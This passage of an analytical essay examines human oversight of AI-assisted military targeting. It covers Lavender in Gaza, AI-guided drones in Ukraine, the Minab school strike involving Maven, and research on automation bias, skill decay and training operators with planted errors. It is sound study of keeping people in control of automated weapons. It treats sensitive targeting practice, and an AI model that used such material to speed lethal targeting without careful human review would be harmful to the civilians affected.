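The Vincennes case can also support the opposite conclusion, that people should have less control. An article in War on the Rocks argues that a human in the loop sometimes makes a system perform worse, for example when a ship must defend itself at superhuman speed. On the Vincennes, the crew misread correct data. The ship had an automatic rule for labelling tracks as enemies, but it applied only at speeds of 1,150 knots or more, three times the airliner's speed.

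However, correct data would not have been enough to decide whether to fire. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, as Crowe pointed out, and an attacking aircraft can climb too. A fully automatic defence would have needed a rule for an unresponsive aircraft approaching from a military airfield during a battle. The commanders who had ordered crews to assume that every track from Iran was hostile might well have chosen a rule that destroyed the airliner, much as an overly broad rule later led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew.

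Better crews may be a more promising remedy. The frigate Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, tracked the same airliner. Its captain judged that it was no threat, and two of his crew thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims. The Sides had an easier judgement to make, because it was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading towards it. Even on the Sides, the correct identification may not have got beyond those two men. One said they had reported it to the officer directing the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it.

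Hawley draws on research by Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe into "high-reliability organisations", which perform dangerous work with few accidents because their members constantly look for errors while they are still small. His examples are air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. He says that Patriot units fell short of this standard in 2003 and still did in 2017. If he is right, some of what Bode and Watts attribute to automation may result from poor organisation, which an army can improve without replacing the weapon. But his examples are an imperfect guide to a crew that has one minute to overrule a machine. Air traffic controllers and deck crews practise on real aircraft every day, whereas a Patriot crew may serve for years without seeing a real missile.

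## Reports from Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Fogarty's investigators could replay the Vincennes's tapes, and the Pentagon published much of what they found. The public has no comparable record of how AI contributed to strikes in Gaza, Ukraine or Iran. Outsiders rely on official statements, leaks about unpublished inquiries, soldiers who speak anonymously, and journalists who reconstruct events from witnesses, satellite images and missile fragments. A fragment can prove whose missile hit a building, but the public depends on insiders to learn why someone aimed it there, and those insiders may want to shift the blame or may be risking their careers by talking.

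### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli military itself disclosed the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures to attack. In November 2023 it wrote on its website that the software extracts intelligence automatically and passes recommendations to a human analyst. Earlier that year, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the war of May 2021, he said, a machine produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them.

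Lavender became known through anonymous testimony. Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the software scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name. The main check was that the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. The officer described himself as "a stamp of approval", almost the same phrase the ICRC uses as a warning.

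Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, so ten officers could finish in three days. The operator in the tanker case had a minute for each decision, three times as long.

According to the officers, the army approved this use of Lavender after staff checked several hundred sampled names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. This figure is more informative than the operator's 92% because it measures how many people on the list belonged there. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed did not. This is an estimate of wrong names rather than deaths, since the army did not attack everyone on the list. The estimate also depends on whom the checkers counted as Hamas operatives. One source told Abraham that the training data had included civil defence workers, and a checker who defined operatives as loosely would have marked such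 workers as correct too.

The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant and more than 100 in an attack on a senior commander. Another program alerted them when a man marked as a target entered his home, so many attacks hit houses at night with families inside. If Lavender mistook a civilian for a junior militant, an attack could therefore kill him and up to 20 people around him for no military advantage.

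### What the Israeli military disputes

In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage every time. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

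The dispute over whether analysts examined each target independently matters more than the dispute over what to call Lavender. A database that combines phone records, contacts and informants' reports about a man can lead an analyst to the same conclusion as a program that gives him a score. Both sides could be telling the truth about how targets were examined, because an army can order careful checks and also demand so many targets that nobody has time for them. Logs of how long analysts kept each file open would largely settle the matter, but the military has not published any.

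The claims about civilian harm have the best support. In *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (2024), the New York Times reported an order of 7 October 2023 that let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged changing its rules after the Hamas attack that day but maintained that it had followed the law. The 20-second review and the 10% error rate still come only from Abraham's sources. The Guardian published the same testimony, but Abraham had supplied it, so the Guardian article does not independently confirm his.

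### Machine-guided drones in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces have adopted machine guidance mainly because of jamming. The pilot of a small attack drone watches live video and steers the drone into its target, but jammers or hills often cut the radio link in the last few hundred metres. On newer drones, the pilot marks the target on the screen, and software tracks it and steers the drone the rest of the way. At the end of 2025, C. J. Chivers reported in the New York Times that a Ukrainian pilot, Lipa, had used such a drone against a position where Russian jamming had already defeated two ordinary ones.

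An ordinary drone that loses its link usually crashes, but a drone that can guide itself to a target chosen by its pilot keeps flying toward it. This drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a human picked the target, and it stays at level 1 on Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale. But once the link fails, the pilot can no longer call off the attack. If the men beside a truck raise their hands in the last few seconds, the drone will hit them anyway.

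Most of the published success rates come from people who promote the technology. Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology agency, told Reuters in 2024 that most units hit their targets with 30% to 50% of their drones and that new pilots might manage only 10%. He predicted about 80% with AI guidance. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Kateryna Bondar, 2025), based largely on interviews, reports that AI guidance raises the rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. That would cut the number of drones needed for a hit from about seven to fewer than two. These rates count any hit on the target the pilot marked, even if the pilot marked the wrong car.

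Software also finds targets. Ukraine's defence ministry has said that its Avengers system recognises about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in video from drones and cameras, or about one every 50 seconds. This is the number of detections, so it may include the same tank several times. The figure does not show how many detections led to an attack or who checked them first.

There is little evidence that drones in Ukraine choose their own targets. In 2023 the Ukrainian company that makes the Saker Scout told *New Scientist* that the drone had carried out attacks on a small scale without human involvement. Nobody has independently confirmed this, and the company benefits from saying it. Bondar concluded that full autonomy had not yet arrived on the battlefield, and estimated that about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 were AI-guided. The share has probably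 grown since. Outsiders will find it hard to tell when drones do start choosing targets, because a video of a drone diving at a vehicle looks the same whether a pilot or a program selected the vehicle.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. The school stood next to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, on land that had once been part of the compound. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, and calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children.

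Counts of the dead differ somewhat. KBC's *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that local authorities counted at least 156 dead, 120 of them children. The newsletter writer Zev Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, cites independent investigators who counted 157. Iranian state media have given higher totals. In March an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that every figure came from sources close to the government, but no later count suggests that the toll was small.

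Reporters from Drop Site News spoke to teachers, parents and the first firefighters at the scene. In WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), the reporter Jeremy Scahill says the first explosion blew in the windows of the preschool. He says a teacher told her children to get under their desks and, after a second strike quickly followed, led the five- and six-year-olds out past the burning school. A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* instead mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. The difference matters for the duty to cancel an attack, because someone might have looked at the site again in 40 minutes, whereas a few seconds would have left no time to reconsider.

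American officials took months to admit even part of this. The US initially denied striking the area, and President Trump suggested without evidence that Iran had done it. Weapons analysts then identified fragments of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that no other country in this war has. In March, Hegseth announced an investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, the headquarters that had carried out the strike. On 19 May Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with US forces, according to Zee News. In June Trump said nobody had deliberately targeted the school, but in July he told Fox News that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what had happened.

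### An entry that nobody corrected

By September 2026, some of the people who ran the Pentagon's investigation had a fairly clear idea of what had happened. That month Bloomberg published an account based on interviews with officials involved in the investigation, and the Los Angeles Times carried it. The officials spoke anonymously and said they could share only part of what they knew. Hindustan Times, Zee News and others repeated Bloomberg's story, so all these reports count as one source.

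The officials described many small failures. US intelligence had listed the site years earlier as a military compound, and nobody changed the entry when it became a school. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

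In late February 2026 the administration demanded an overwhelming first blow, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old military label, and Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally all help review a target. According to The New Indian Express, confidence in the military label stayed high as the site moved through these stages.

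Unlike an operator who accepts a doubtful score, the reviewers may each have done their own task properly. A lawyer who asks whether a Revolutionary Guard base is a military objective will answer yes, and an engineer can choose a suitable missile for it. But five checks that all start from the same database entry cannot catch a mistake in that entry, so at least one needed to start from evidence about the building itself.

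The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams map the civilians around a target, estimate how many are present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Before the Minab strike, Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people across the department, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that no member of the team reviewed the site, partly for lack of staff and partly because commanders had chosen not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the site, but its painted walls and football pitch suggest that it might have.

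### What Maven did and did not do

No published report shows that an AI system chose the school by itself, as The New Indian Express states. The wrong label was a human error made years before Maven's use in Iran. Cooper has said that people kept the final say over what to attack and when.

Maven still seems to have contributed to the strike in two ways. First, it sped up the planning. In earlier wars, staff needed hours to compile lists of proposed targets and work out how each one served the operation's aims. Officials said that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. That figure covers only the preparation of lists, and nobody has disclosed how long any person spent on the school. But staff who spend hours on a list have more chances to notice something odd about one of its entries.

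Some people at Central Command also expected Maven to warn them about stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know where this expectation came from. The expectation led to an error of omission. It is hard to train people to avoid such errors because they have no wrong recommendation to question.

Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It added that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people who know the contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract's terms.

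Palantir's defence is partly fair, since a company that sells a map viewer does not guarantee the maps. But Palantir has employees at Central Command's headquarters to keep its software running, so it was in a good position to learn what users believed about the software. According to one anonymous source, after the strike the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags contradictions, and the function has already found some. Such a check was therefore technically possible within months. It is not publicly known whether anyone had asked for one before February.

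The new function could save lives, but it also makes the users' old belief partly true. If the function finds most stale entries, reviewers will have even less reason to look for the rest, as happened in the studies of very reliable aids that Lyell and Coiera reviewed. Central Command would need to tell its staff both what the function finds and what it misses.

### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Reviewing 1,000 targets for 20 minutes each would take 333 person-hours, or 28 reviewers each working a 12-hour shift. Twenty minutes is enough to open a recent satellite image, compare it with the database entry and search public sources for the address. If an imagery analyst, a targeting officer and a lawyer each needed 20 minutes per target, the work would take 1,000 person-hours and three times as many staff. At one minute per target,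 one person could get through the list in 17 hours.

| Time per target | Person-hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers needed round the clock for one day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 6 | 1 |
| 1 minute | 17 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 4 |
| 20 minutes | 333 | 14 |
| 20 minutes, three specialists | 1,000 | 42 |

The reviewers do not have to do all this on the day of the attack, because staff prepare many targets in advance. The New Indian Express describes planners assessing the list for Iran over several days. In four days, ten people working a little over eight hours a day could have spent 20 minutes on every target. Central Command's civilian-harm team had ten people before the cuts. Its one remaining member would have needed 42 eight-hour days to do the same work. This is a rough comparison because a full civilian-harm review can take much longer than 20 minutes, but it makes lack of time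 a weak excuse for a force that could carry out 1,000 strikes.

Preparing targets early also increases the risk that a site will change before it is attacked, as Minab illustrates. American doctrine therefore has units confirm planned targets shortly before they attack. Four reviewers, spending five minutes on a recent image of each site, could have checked every site in one day. They might have missed a clinic inside a barracks, but they could well have spotted a school with a football pitch.

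Commanders could also have attacked fewer targets on the first day. They had a serious military reason for striking many at once, since Iran's forces might otherwise have dispersed or fired back. This reason is strongest for missile launchers and aircraft, and weaker for a building that would still have been there on the second day and whose database entry nobody had checked for years.

### The UN mission's findings

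The only official body to publish conclusions about Minab is the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, three experts who work for the UN Human Rights Council. On 17 September 2026 they found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, both in Minab and in a strike the same day on a sports complex in the town of Lamerd. The US denies carrying out the Lamerd strike. The report is not binding but could serve as evidence in later cases, according to NHPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026).

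The mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact". This means that the missiles hit the building the crews aimed at, rather than straying from the base next door. It does not show that the crews knew the building was a school, because the finding would also hold if they believed it was a naval facility. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* overstates the finding by presenting it as intent to strike a civilian target.

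The New Republic's *U.N. Finds Trump Likely Committed War Crimes in Iran War* quotes the mission's harsher finding, that the failure to update the databases and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The experts say the US attacked while "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". If so, this was recklessness, which some of the legal rules discussed earlier cover but the Rome Statute generally does not.

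This is hard to reconcile with the officials' account that reviewers were confident the site was military, because people who are sure of a label are not aware of a substantial risk that it is wrong. The two accounts could both be true if people higher up were aware of the risk because they knew that the databases were old and that the civilian-harm staff had gone. Truthout reports that the mission also relied on statements in which Trump and Hegseth dismissed practices meant to protect civilians. Those statements support a finding about the state's attitude, but a prosecutor would still have to show what a particular person knew about this strike.

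The accounts also differ on why the US attacked the site. The mission says the US relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg emphasised the outdated label and the plan to cripple the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Both explanations could be true, but if the intelligence about the commander led to the strike, Maven's ranking of the building mattered less than Bloomberg's account suggests, and the decisive mistake was trusting that intelligence.

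The mission's evidence is only partly independent of the American leaks. Its experts cited survivors who said the missiles struck twice, and they noted that only the US has Tomahawks. But they also cited press reports about the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry, according to KBC. They wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, Shalev reports. The State Department later said it gave the findings no credibility, and a White House spokeswoman said the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights". Neither statement addressed the evidence about the school.

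### What secrecy hides

The Pentagon says its investigation continues, but the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said it had been all but complete for months. Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports for CNN that the investigator submitted findings to Central Command in April. A US official said the delay was due to the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved many layers. That may be true, since the database entry alone had a history of about a decade, but the explanation is also convenient for Central Command, which carried out the strike, appointed the investigator and received his findings.

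The military normally assesses a notable strike in three stages. Within a week of the Minab strike, analysts had completed the first two, which showed that the US was responsible. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency would have examined all the relevant imagery and intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered this stage, according to Cohen's three anonymous sources. The US official said the investigation replaced it and the two could not run at the same time, but one of the sources said they could have.

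The same sources said that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with those involved, so that only a handful of officers could read them. Other commanders were still bombing Iran, and some may have been using target lists with entries as old as Minab's. Secrecy can keep useful facts from an enemy, but here it limited public accountability and may also have kept those facts from the people best placed to prevent another such strike.

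Members of Congress have had little more success getting the report. In June a group of senators tried to withhold Hegseth's travel money until it arrived (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In July Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers meant to hold the report back until after the midterm elections (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The story does not mention any disciplinary action. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers had just complained to Hegseth of an "apparent lack of action and accountability". The Russian news site 72news.ru (2026), drawing partly on The Atlantic, reported that the causes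 were still unpublished on 22 November.

The Pentagon has been more willing to publish totals, such as 13,000 targets hit in the first weeks of the war. Such totals don't show whether people controlled the strikes. To estimate how often reviewers missed an error, outsiders would need to know how many targets reviewers rejected, how long they spent on each target, and how many strikes hit something other than what the database listed. Minab became known because the missiles killed more than a hundred children in a city and left identifiable fragments. If a similar mistake had destroyed an empty warehouse, the Pentagon would probably have counted it as a target destroyed. The armies in Gaza and Ukraine haven't released review times or error rates either.

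A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final Minab report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. The 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing.

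## What continuous operator training needs to involve

Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to warn them about stale intelligence. Training could have corrected that belief, but a briefing might not have changed how they worked, because people who know a machine can fail often still act as if it won't. Some of the clearest evidence on what changes this behaviour comes from experiments in Berlin, in which engineering students looked after the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft.

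### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, first taught 24 students to find and repair faults by hand, then had them work with software that raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers warned all the students that the software might fail and told them to check it. For half the students, the software overlooked two of ten faults during practice, and the researchers gave these students feedback on how well they had detected the faults on their own.

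In the test that followed, the software handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had practiced with missed alarms. The software soon missed another fault, and this time the two groups did about equally well, probably because both had now seen it fail. Finally, it gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Practice with missed alarms made no difference here.

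The students had learned to distrust the alarm but not the diagnosis. In an earlier Berlin experiment, practice with wrong diagnoses made students check diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely while the alarm was silent. An operator who has practised only on tankers that the software misidentified as rocket carriers may therefore still overlook people the software failed to mark.

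In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) tested how long such a lesson lasts. They had 88 students work with similar software, which misdiagnosed the first fault of the session for half of them. Every student then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early misdiagnosis followed the final one, compared with nine of the other 44.

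Almost all of this difference came from the short sessions, in which the early failure had happened only about half an hour earlier. In those sessions, none of the students who had seen the failure followed the wrong diagnosis, while six of the others did. In the two-hour sessions, two of those who had seen the failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with three of the others. These numbers are too small to prove that the lesson wears off, and the students who had seen a failure kept checking slightly more of the data throughout. But the results are a reason not to rely on a single bad experience at the start of an operator's career.

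Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. An army that logs whether an operator opened the second image would count those four as careful.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this kind of research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and reached a gloomier conclusion. They write that automation bias affects experts and novices, individuals and teams, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and simple practice doesn't overcome it either. These findings are compatible with those of the Berlin experiments, in which Manzey also took part, because practice with failures makes mistakes less common without eliminating them. An army therefore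 has to measure how many mistakes remain after training.

### What general courses on AI achieve

Many organisations would start with a course on how AI works. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, tested doctors who had completed 20 hours of such teaching. According to its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the teaching covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. Some doctors then received AI recommendations that contained errors and others received error-free ones, but all were free to ignore the AI.

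*Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement by the Saudi university KAUST of a talk on the research, reports that accuracy was 14 percentage points lower among doctors who got wrong AI advice. The announcement describes the comparison group as unassisted, but the trial's abstract says that group had error-free AI advice. If so, part of the gap comes from the correct advice the first group didn't get, and the errors did less damage than the figure suggests. The trial shows that doctors were still vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training, but it cannot show whether they would have done worse without the course, because all of them had taken it.

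*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes more encouraging evidence from experiments by Chiang and Yin. After lessons on AI, participants relied on a model when it performed well and held back when its output was uncertain or flawed. The paper also claims that people with moderate AI literacy have the best-calibrated trust, and that very heavy users may rely on AI too much.

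*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* attributes well-calibrated trust in AI to depth of understanding rather than exposure. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants with moderate experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers on its advice. This need not contradict the claim, because changing an answer is sometimes right and experience is not the same as knowledge. If understanding matters more than exposure, a soldier who uses a chatbot every day has learned little from it that will help her judge a targeting system.

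Attitudes and effort matter as well as knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions on an annotation task. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. A general course might change operators' views of AI, but it doesn't reduce the work of making a correction. An army therefore has reason to keep the general course short and spend most of the training time on the system the operator will use.

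### What operators need to practise

The tanker operator needed to know which trucks her software confused, and which trucks its makers had trained and tested it on. Most of the Berlin students failed to act on the kind of warning a paragraph in a manual would give her. She could instead work through past cases where the army knows what the trucks were, including tankers the software flagged and rocket carriers it missed, until she can predict where it will go wrong.

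She could learn how much to trust a score of 92% in the same way. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw how confident an AI was, guessed whether its answer was right, and found out immediately. They learned to adjust for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident, and even got better at judging one that was less accurate the more confident it was. This suggests that training can teach the skill, but on the job an operator may never find out what a missile really hit, so she needs to practice on an archive of cases with known answers.

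Wood, who compares operators to dog handlers, argues that in war a list of dos and don'ts is no substitute for a close working relationship with the system. By extension, operators could take part in training and testing the software, as handlers do with dogs. They would see it fail, and they might notice, for example, that the test pictures contain none of the trucks common in the area. However, people who helped to make a system may become too fond of it. Software can also change more abruptly than a dog, because a developer can replace it between two shifts. Wood treats the comparison as a starting point and says that parts of it need to be dropped.

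During exercises, operators should judge the picture before they see what the software recommends. The aircraft and robot experiments left open whether this helps, but *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites other research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. The tanker operator would mark the vehicle as a rocket carrier, a different truck or impossible to identify, and then see the score. If there is no time to do this for every real target, she could do it for one in ten to keep up the habit.

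*Trusting the Tool* also cites a finding that people who work with a fluent AI assistant feel they understand a great deal when they have learned the least. A trainee's confidence is therefore poor evidence that she is ready, particularly if a chatbot taught her.

Cross-checking is hard to teach because trainees have to learn what counts as a second source. The specialists who reviewed the school in Minab could all have looked at the target and still relied on the same old database entry. An exercise could ask trainees to trace each item on the screen back to the sensor, informant or file it came from, and to reject a target if every item comes from the same source. The exercise could also require them to describe the second image in writing before the system accepts their approval, because a description such as "white cylinder, no launch rails, six people" is hard to write without examining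 the image.

Operators also have to recognise conditions in which nobody has tested the software. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that safe use depends on people noticing when a system is more reliable and when it is less so, and that raising or lowering their average trust does not achieve this. If developers tested the software on parked trucks in desert daylight, the exercises should include muddy trucks in a town at dusk. Some of these examples should have high confidence scores, so that trainees learn that the software can give such scores even in unfamiliar conditions.

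Trainees need to learn to act on doubts about a target as well as recognise them. They should practise refusing, explaining why in one sentence, and passing the case to someone who can get more information, while an instructor playing a senior officer presses them for a decision. Senior officers should practise responding, because a voiced doubt, as on the Vincennes, helps only if the commander acts on it.

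Finally, an operator can correctly identify an enemy vehicle and still be wrong to attack it. Drawing on the researchers Malle and Ullman, Wood distinguishes trusting a system to be capable and reliable from trusting it to be sincere and ethical. He describes a targeting system that finds enemy vehicles reliably but takes no account of nearby civilians. Exercises therefore need cases in which the software has correctly found a rocket carrier but the strike would be unlawful, perhaps because 40 people are queuing for water next to it. In other cases, the queue should form after the operator has approved the strike, so that she has to call it off.

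Instructors could let trainees take as long as they like over each decision at first, then shorten the time. If most of them judge civilian harm sensibly in five minutes but badly in one, the time limit is the problem, and more training is unlikely to fix it.

### How quickly skills fade

Operators must also be able to work without the software, because the enemy may jam its data, a server may fail, or the operators may have good reason to think its output is wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that when a person has to take over from automation, something has probably gone wrong already and the situation calls for unusual actions, so that person needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

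Daily work with the software does little to maintain that skill. An operator who approves 400 recommendations a day gets hardly any practice at finding a rocket carrier by herself, and nobody tells her when she misses an error. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people had trouble going back to manual work after using the most automated of three aids.

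In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Arthur, Bennett and colleagues combined 178 results on how much skill people lose when they stop practising. On average, performance fell by almost one standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's scores vary. It fell more on mental tasks (1.15 standard deviations) than on physical ones (0.75). A fall of 1.15 means that the average person after the break did about as well as someone who had outscored only an eighth of the group straight after training.

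According to the study's summary, the loss grows to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. In the detailed results, however, it does not grow steadily. It was about 1.5 after one to two weeks, 0.65 after one to three months, and 1.3 after more than a year, though the last figure comes from only three results. Different experiments used different tasks, so an army cannot use these numbers to decide when to retrain. They do show that serious losses can appear within weeks.

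*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is a better guide to timing because it draws on 457 reports and treats time as continuous. After about six and a half months without using a skill, people had lost half of the accuracy they had gained, but they took 13 months to lose half of the speed. Someone who returns after a long break may therefore feel competent because she is still quick.

Suppose training raises the share of errors that an operator catches from 30% to 80%. If she then loses half of this gain, she catches 55% and lets through 22 or 23 of 50 wrong recommendations instead of 10. This is a rough guide, because the 2025 study covers skills that involve movement, and judging pictures is mainly mental. If the older comparison holds, that judgement fades faster than those skills do.

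Arthur and colleagues also found that people lost about twice as much skill when tested under different conditions from those they had learned in. This finding rests on only four results, but it is a reason to train operators at their own screens, with the usual noise and interruptions, instead of in a classroom.

### When to train again

Airlines face a similar problem, because pilots who rely on an autopilot must be able to cope when it fails. International standards require airlines to check each pilot's flying technique and emergency procedures twice a year, and two similar checks within four months do not meet the requirement. Much of this checking takes place in simulators, where an instructor can repeat an engine failure as often as necessary. Targeting software is even easier to simulate, since the operator works from pictures and numbers on a screen.

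An aircraft behaves much the same in June as in January, and a pilot who moves to another type of aircraft has to qualify on it. But an update can make targeting software behave more like a new type without changing how the screen looks. Suppose the old and new versions each make 50 errors on the same 1,000 test images, but share only 20 of those errors. The developer can truthfully report that accuracy has not changed, but the operator has learned to watch for 30 errors that no longer occur and doesn't know about 30 new ones.

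Retraining everyone after every small correction would be impractical if updates arrive weekly. A reasonable rule would be to run the old and new versions on the same archive of images and compare their mistakes. If the mistakes are nearly the same, a short notice to operators is enough. If the new version makes different kinds of mistakes, operators should see examples and pass a test before they use it on real targets.

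Enemies make training obsolete as well. Once they know that the software looks for launch rails, they can hide the rails under a tarpaulin or weld pipes to farm trucks. Troops also move to new regions, and experienced operators leave for other posts and take what they have learned with them. The calendar alone is therefore a poor basis for a schedule:

| What has happened | What may be out of date | What the operator should do |
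|---|---|---|
| Three months have passed | Skill at catching errors and working unaided | A short test and a session without the software |
| An update changed the pattern of errors | Knowledge of typical mistakes and of what a score means | Study old and new errors, then pass a test |
| The unit has moved, or the season has changed | Sense of what is normal in the area | Practise on local images |
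| The enemy has adopted new decoys or tactics | Knowledge of what deceives the software | Practise on recent cases |
| A new operator has arrived, or one has returned | All of these | Pass the full test on the current version |

The three-month interval is a judgement, and nobody has tested such a schedule on people who review targets. If accuracy fades at a steady rate, an operator loses about a quarter of the accuracy she gained from training over three months. An army should adjust the interval once it has results of its own.

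The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a set of recommendations with contributions from 49 specialists, also calls for continuous education and training, for policymakers, developers and testers as well as operators. It recommends constant communication between these groups. Training depends on that communication because operators on shift are often the first to see a new decoy, and next month's exercise can include it only if they can report it. The recommendations are based on the contributors' experience rather than on experiments, so they are better evidence of what practitioners think is missing than of how much it would help.

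### A test with planted errors

An army should measure what operators do instead of asking how much they trust the software. Researchers measure trust in so many different ways that their results are often hard to compare, as *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* notes. A simpler test is to hide known errors among correct recommendations and count how many each operator catches.

Suppose the army wants to be 95% confident that an operator catches at least 90% of errors. If her true rate were exactly 90%, she would catch 29 planted errors in a row with a probability of 0.9^29, or about 4.7%. This is below 5%, so a perfect score on 29 errors is enough. A perfect score on 28 would not be enough, because 0.9^28 is about 5.2%. If the army allows one miss, it needs to plant 46 errors.

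| Errors the operator really catches | Chance of catching all 29 | Chance of catching at least 45 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 23% | 32% |
| 99% | 75% | 92% |

Both tests are good at keeping weak operators out, but they also fail most people who catch 95% of errors. An army short of staff would be tempted to allow resits, which would weaken the tests. Someone who catches 90% of errors has a 38% chance of passing the 29-error version at least once in ten attempts. It would be better to have operators practise first and then count all their results.

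The test also needs a limit on wrong rejections, since an operator who rejected everything would catch all 29 errors. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, the test will include 551 correct ones along with the 29 errors, and the army might fail anyone who rejects more than 55 of the correct ones.

That makes 580 recommendations per test, or almost ten hours of work at one minute each. Four tests a year would take each operator about one working week, or nearly five weeks at five minutes per recommendation. Instructors also have to find cases with known answers and keep replacing them, because operators can tell each other the answers.

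An army could shorten the test to about an hour by making half of the recommendations wrong, but operators would soon notice and become more suspicious than usual. It could instead spread the errors over normal shifts, much as airport security software adds pictures of imaginary weapons to the X-ray images of real bags. Two errors a week would add up to 29 in about 15 weeks, and the operator would never know when she was being tested. But an operator who misses a planted error has approved a strike. The system would have to block the order and reveal the error at once, and a fault in the block could kill someone. Replaying old missions on exercise days would be safer and almost as realistic.

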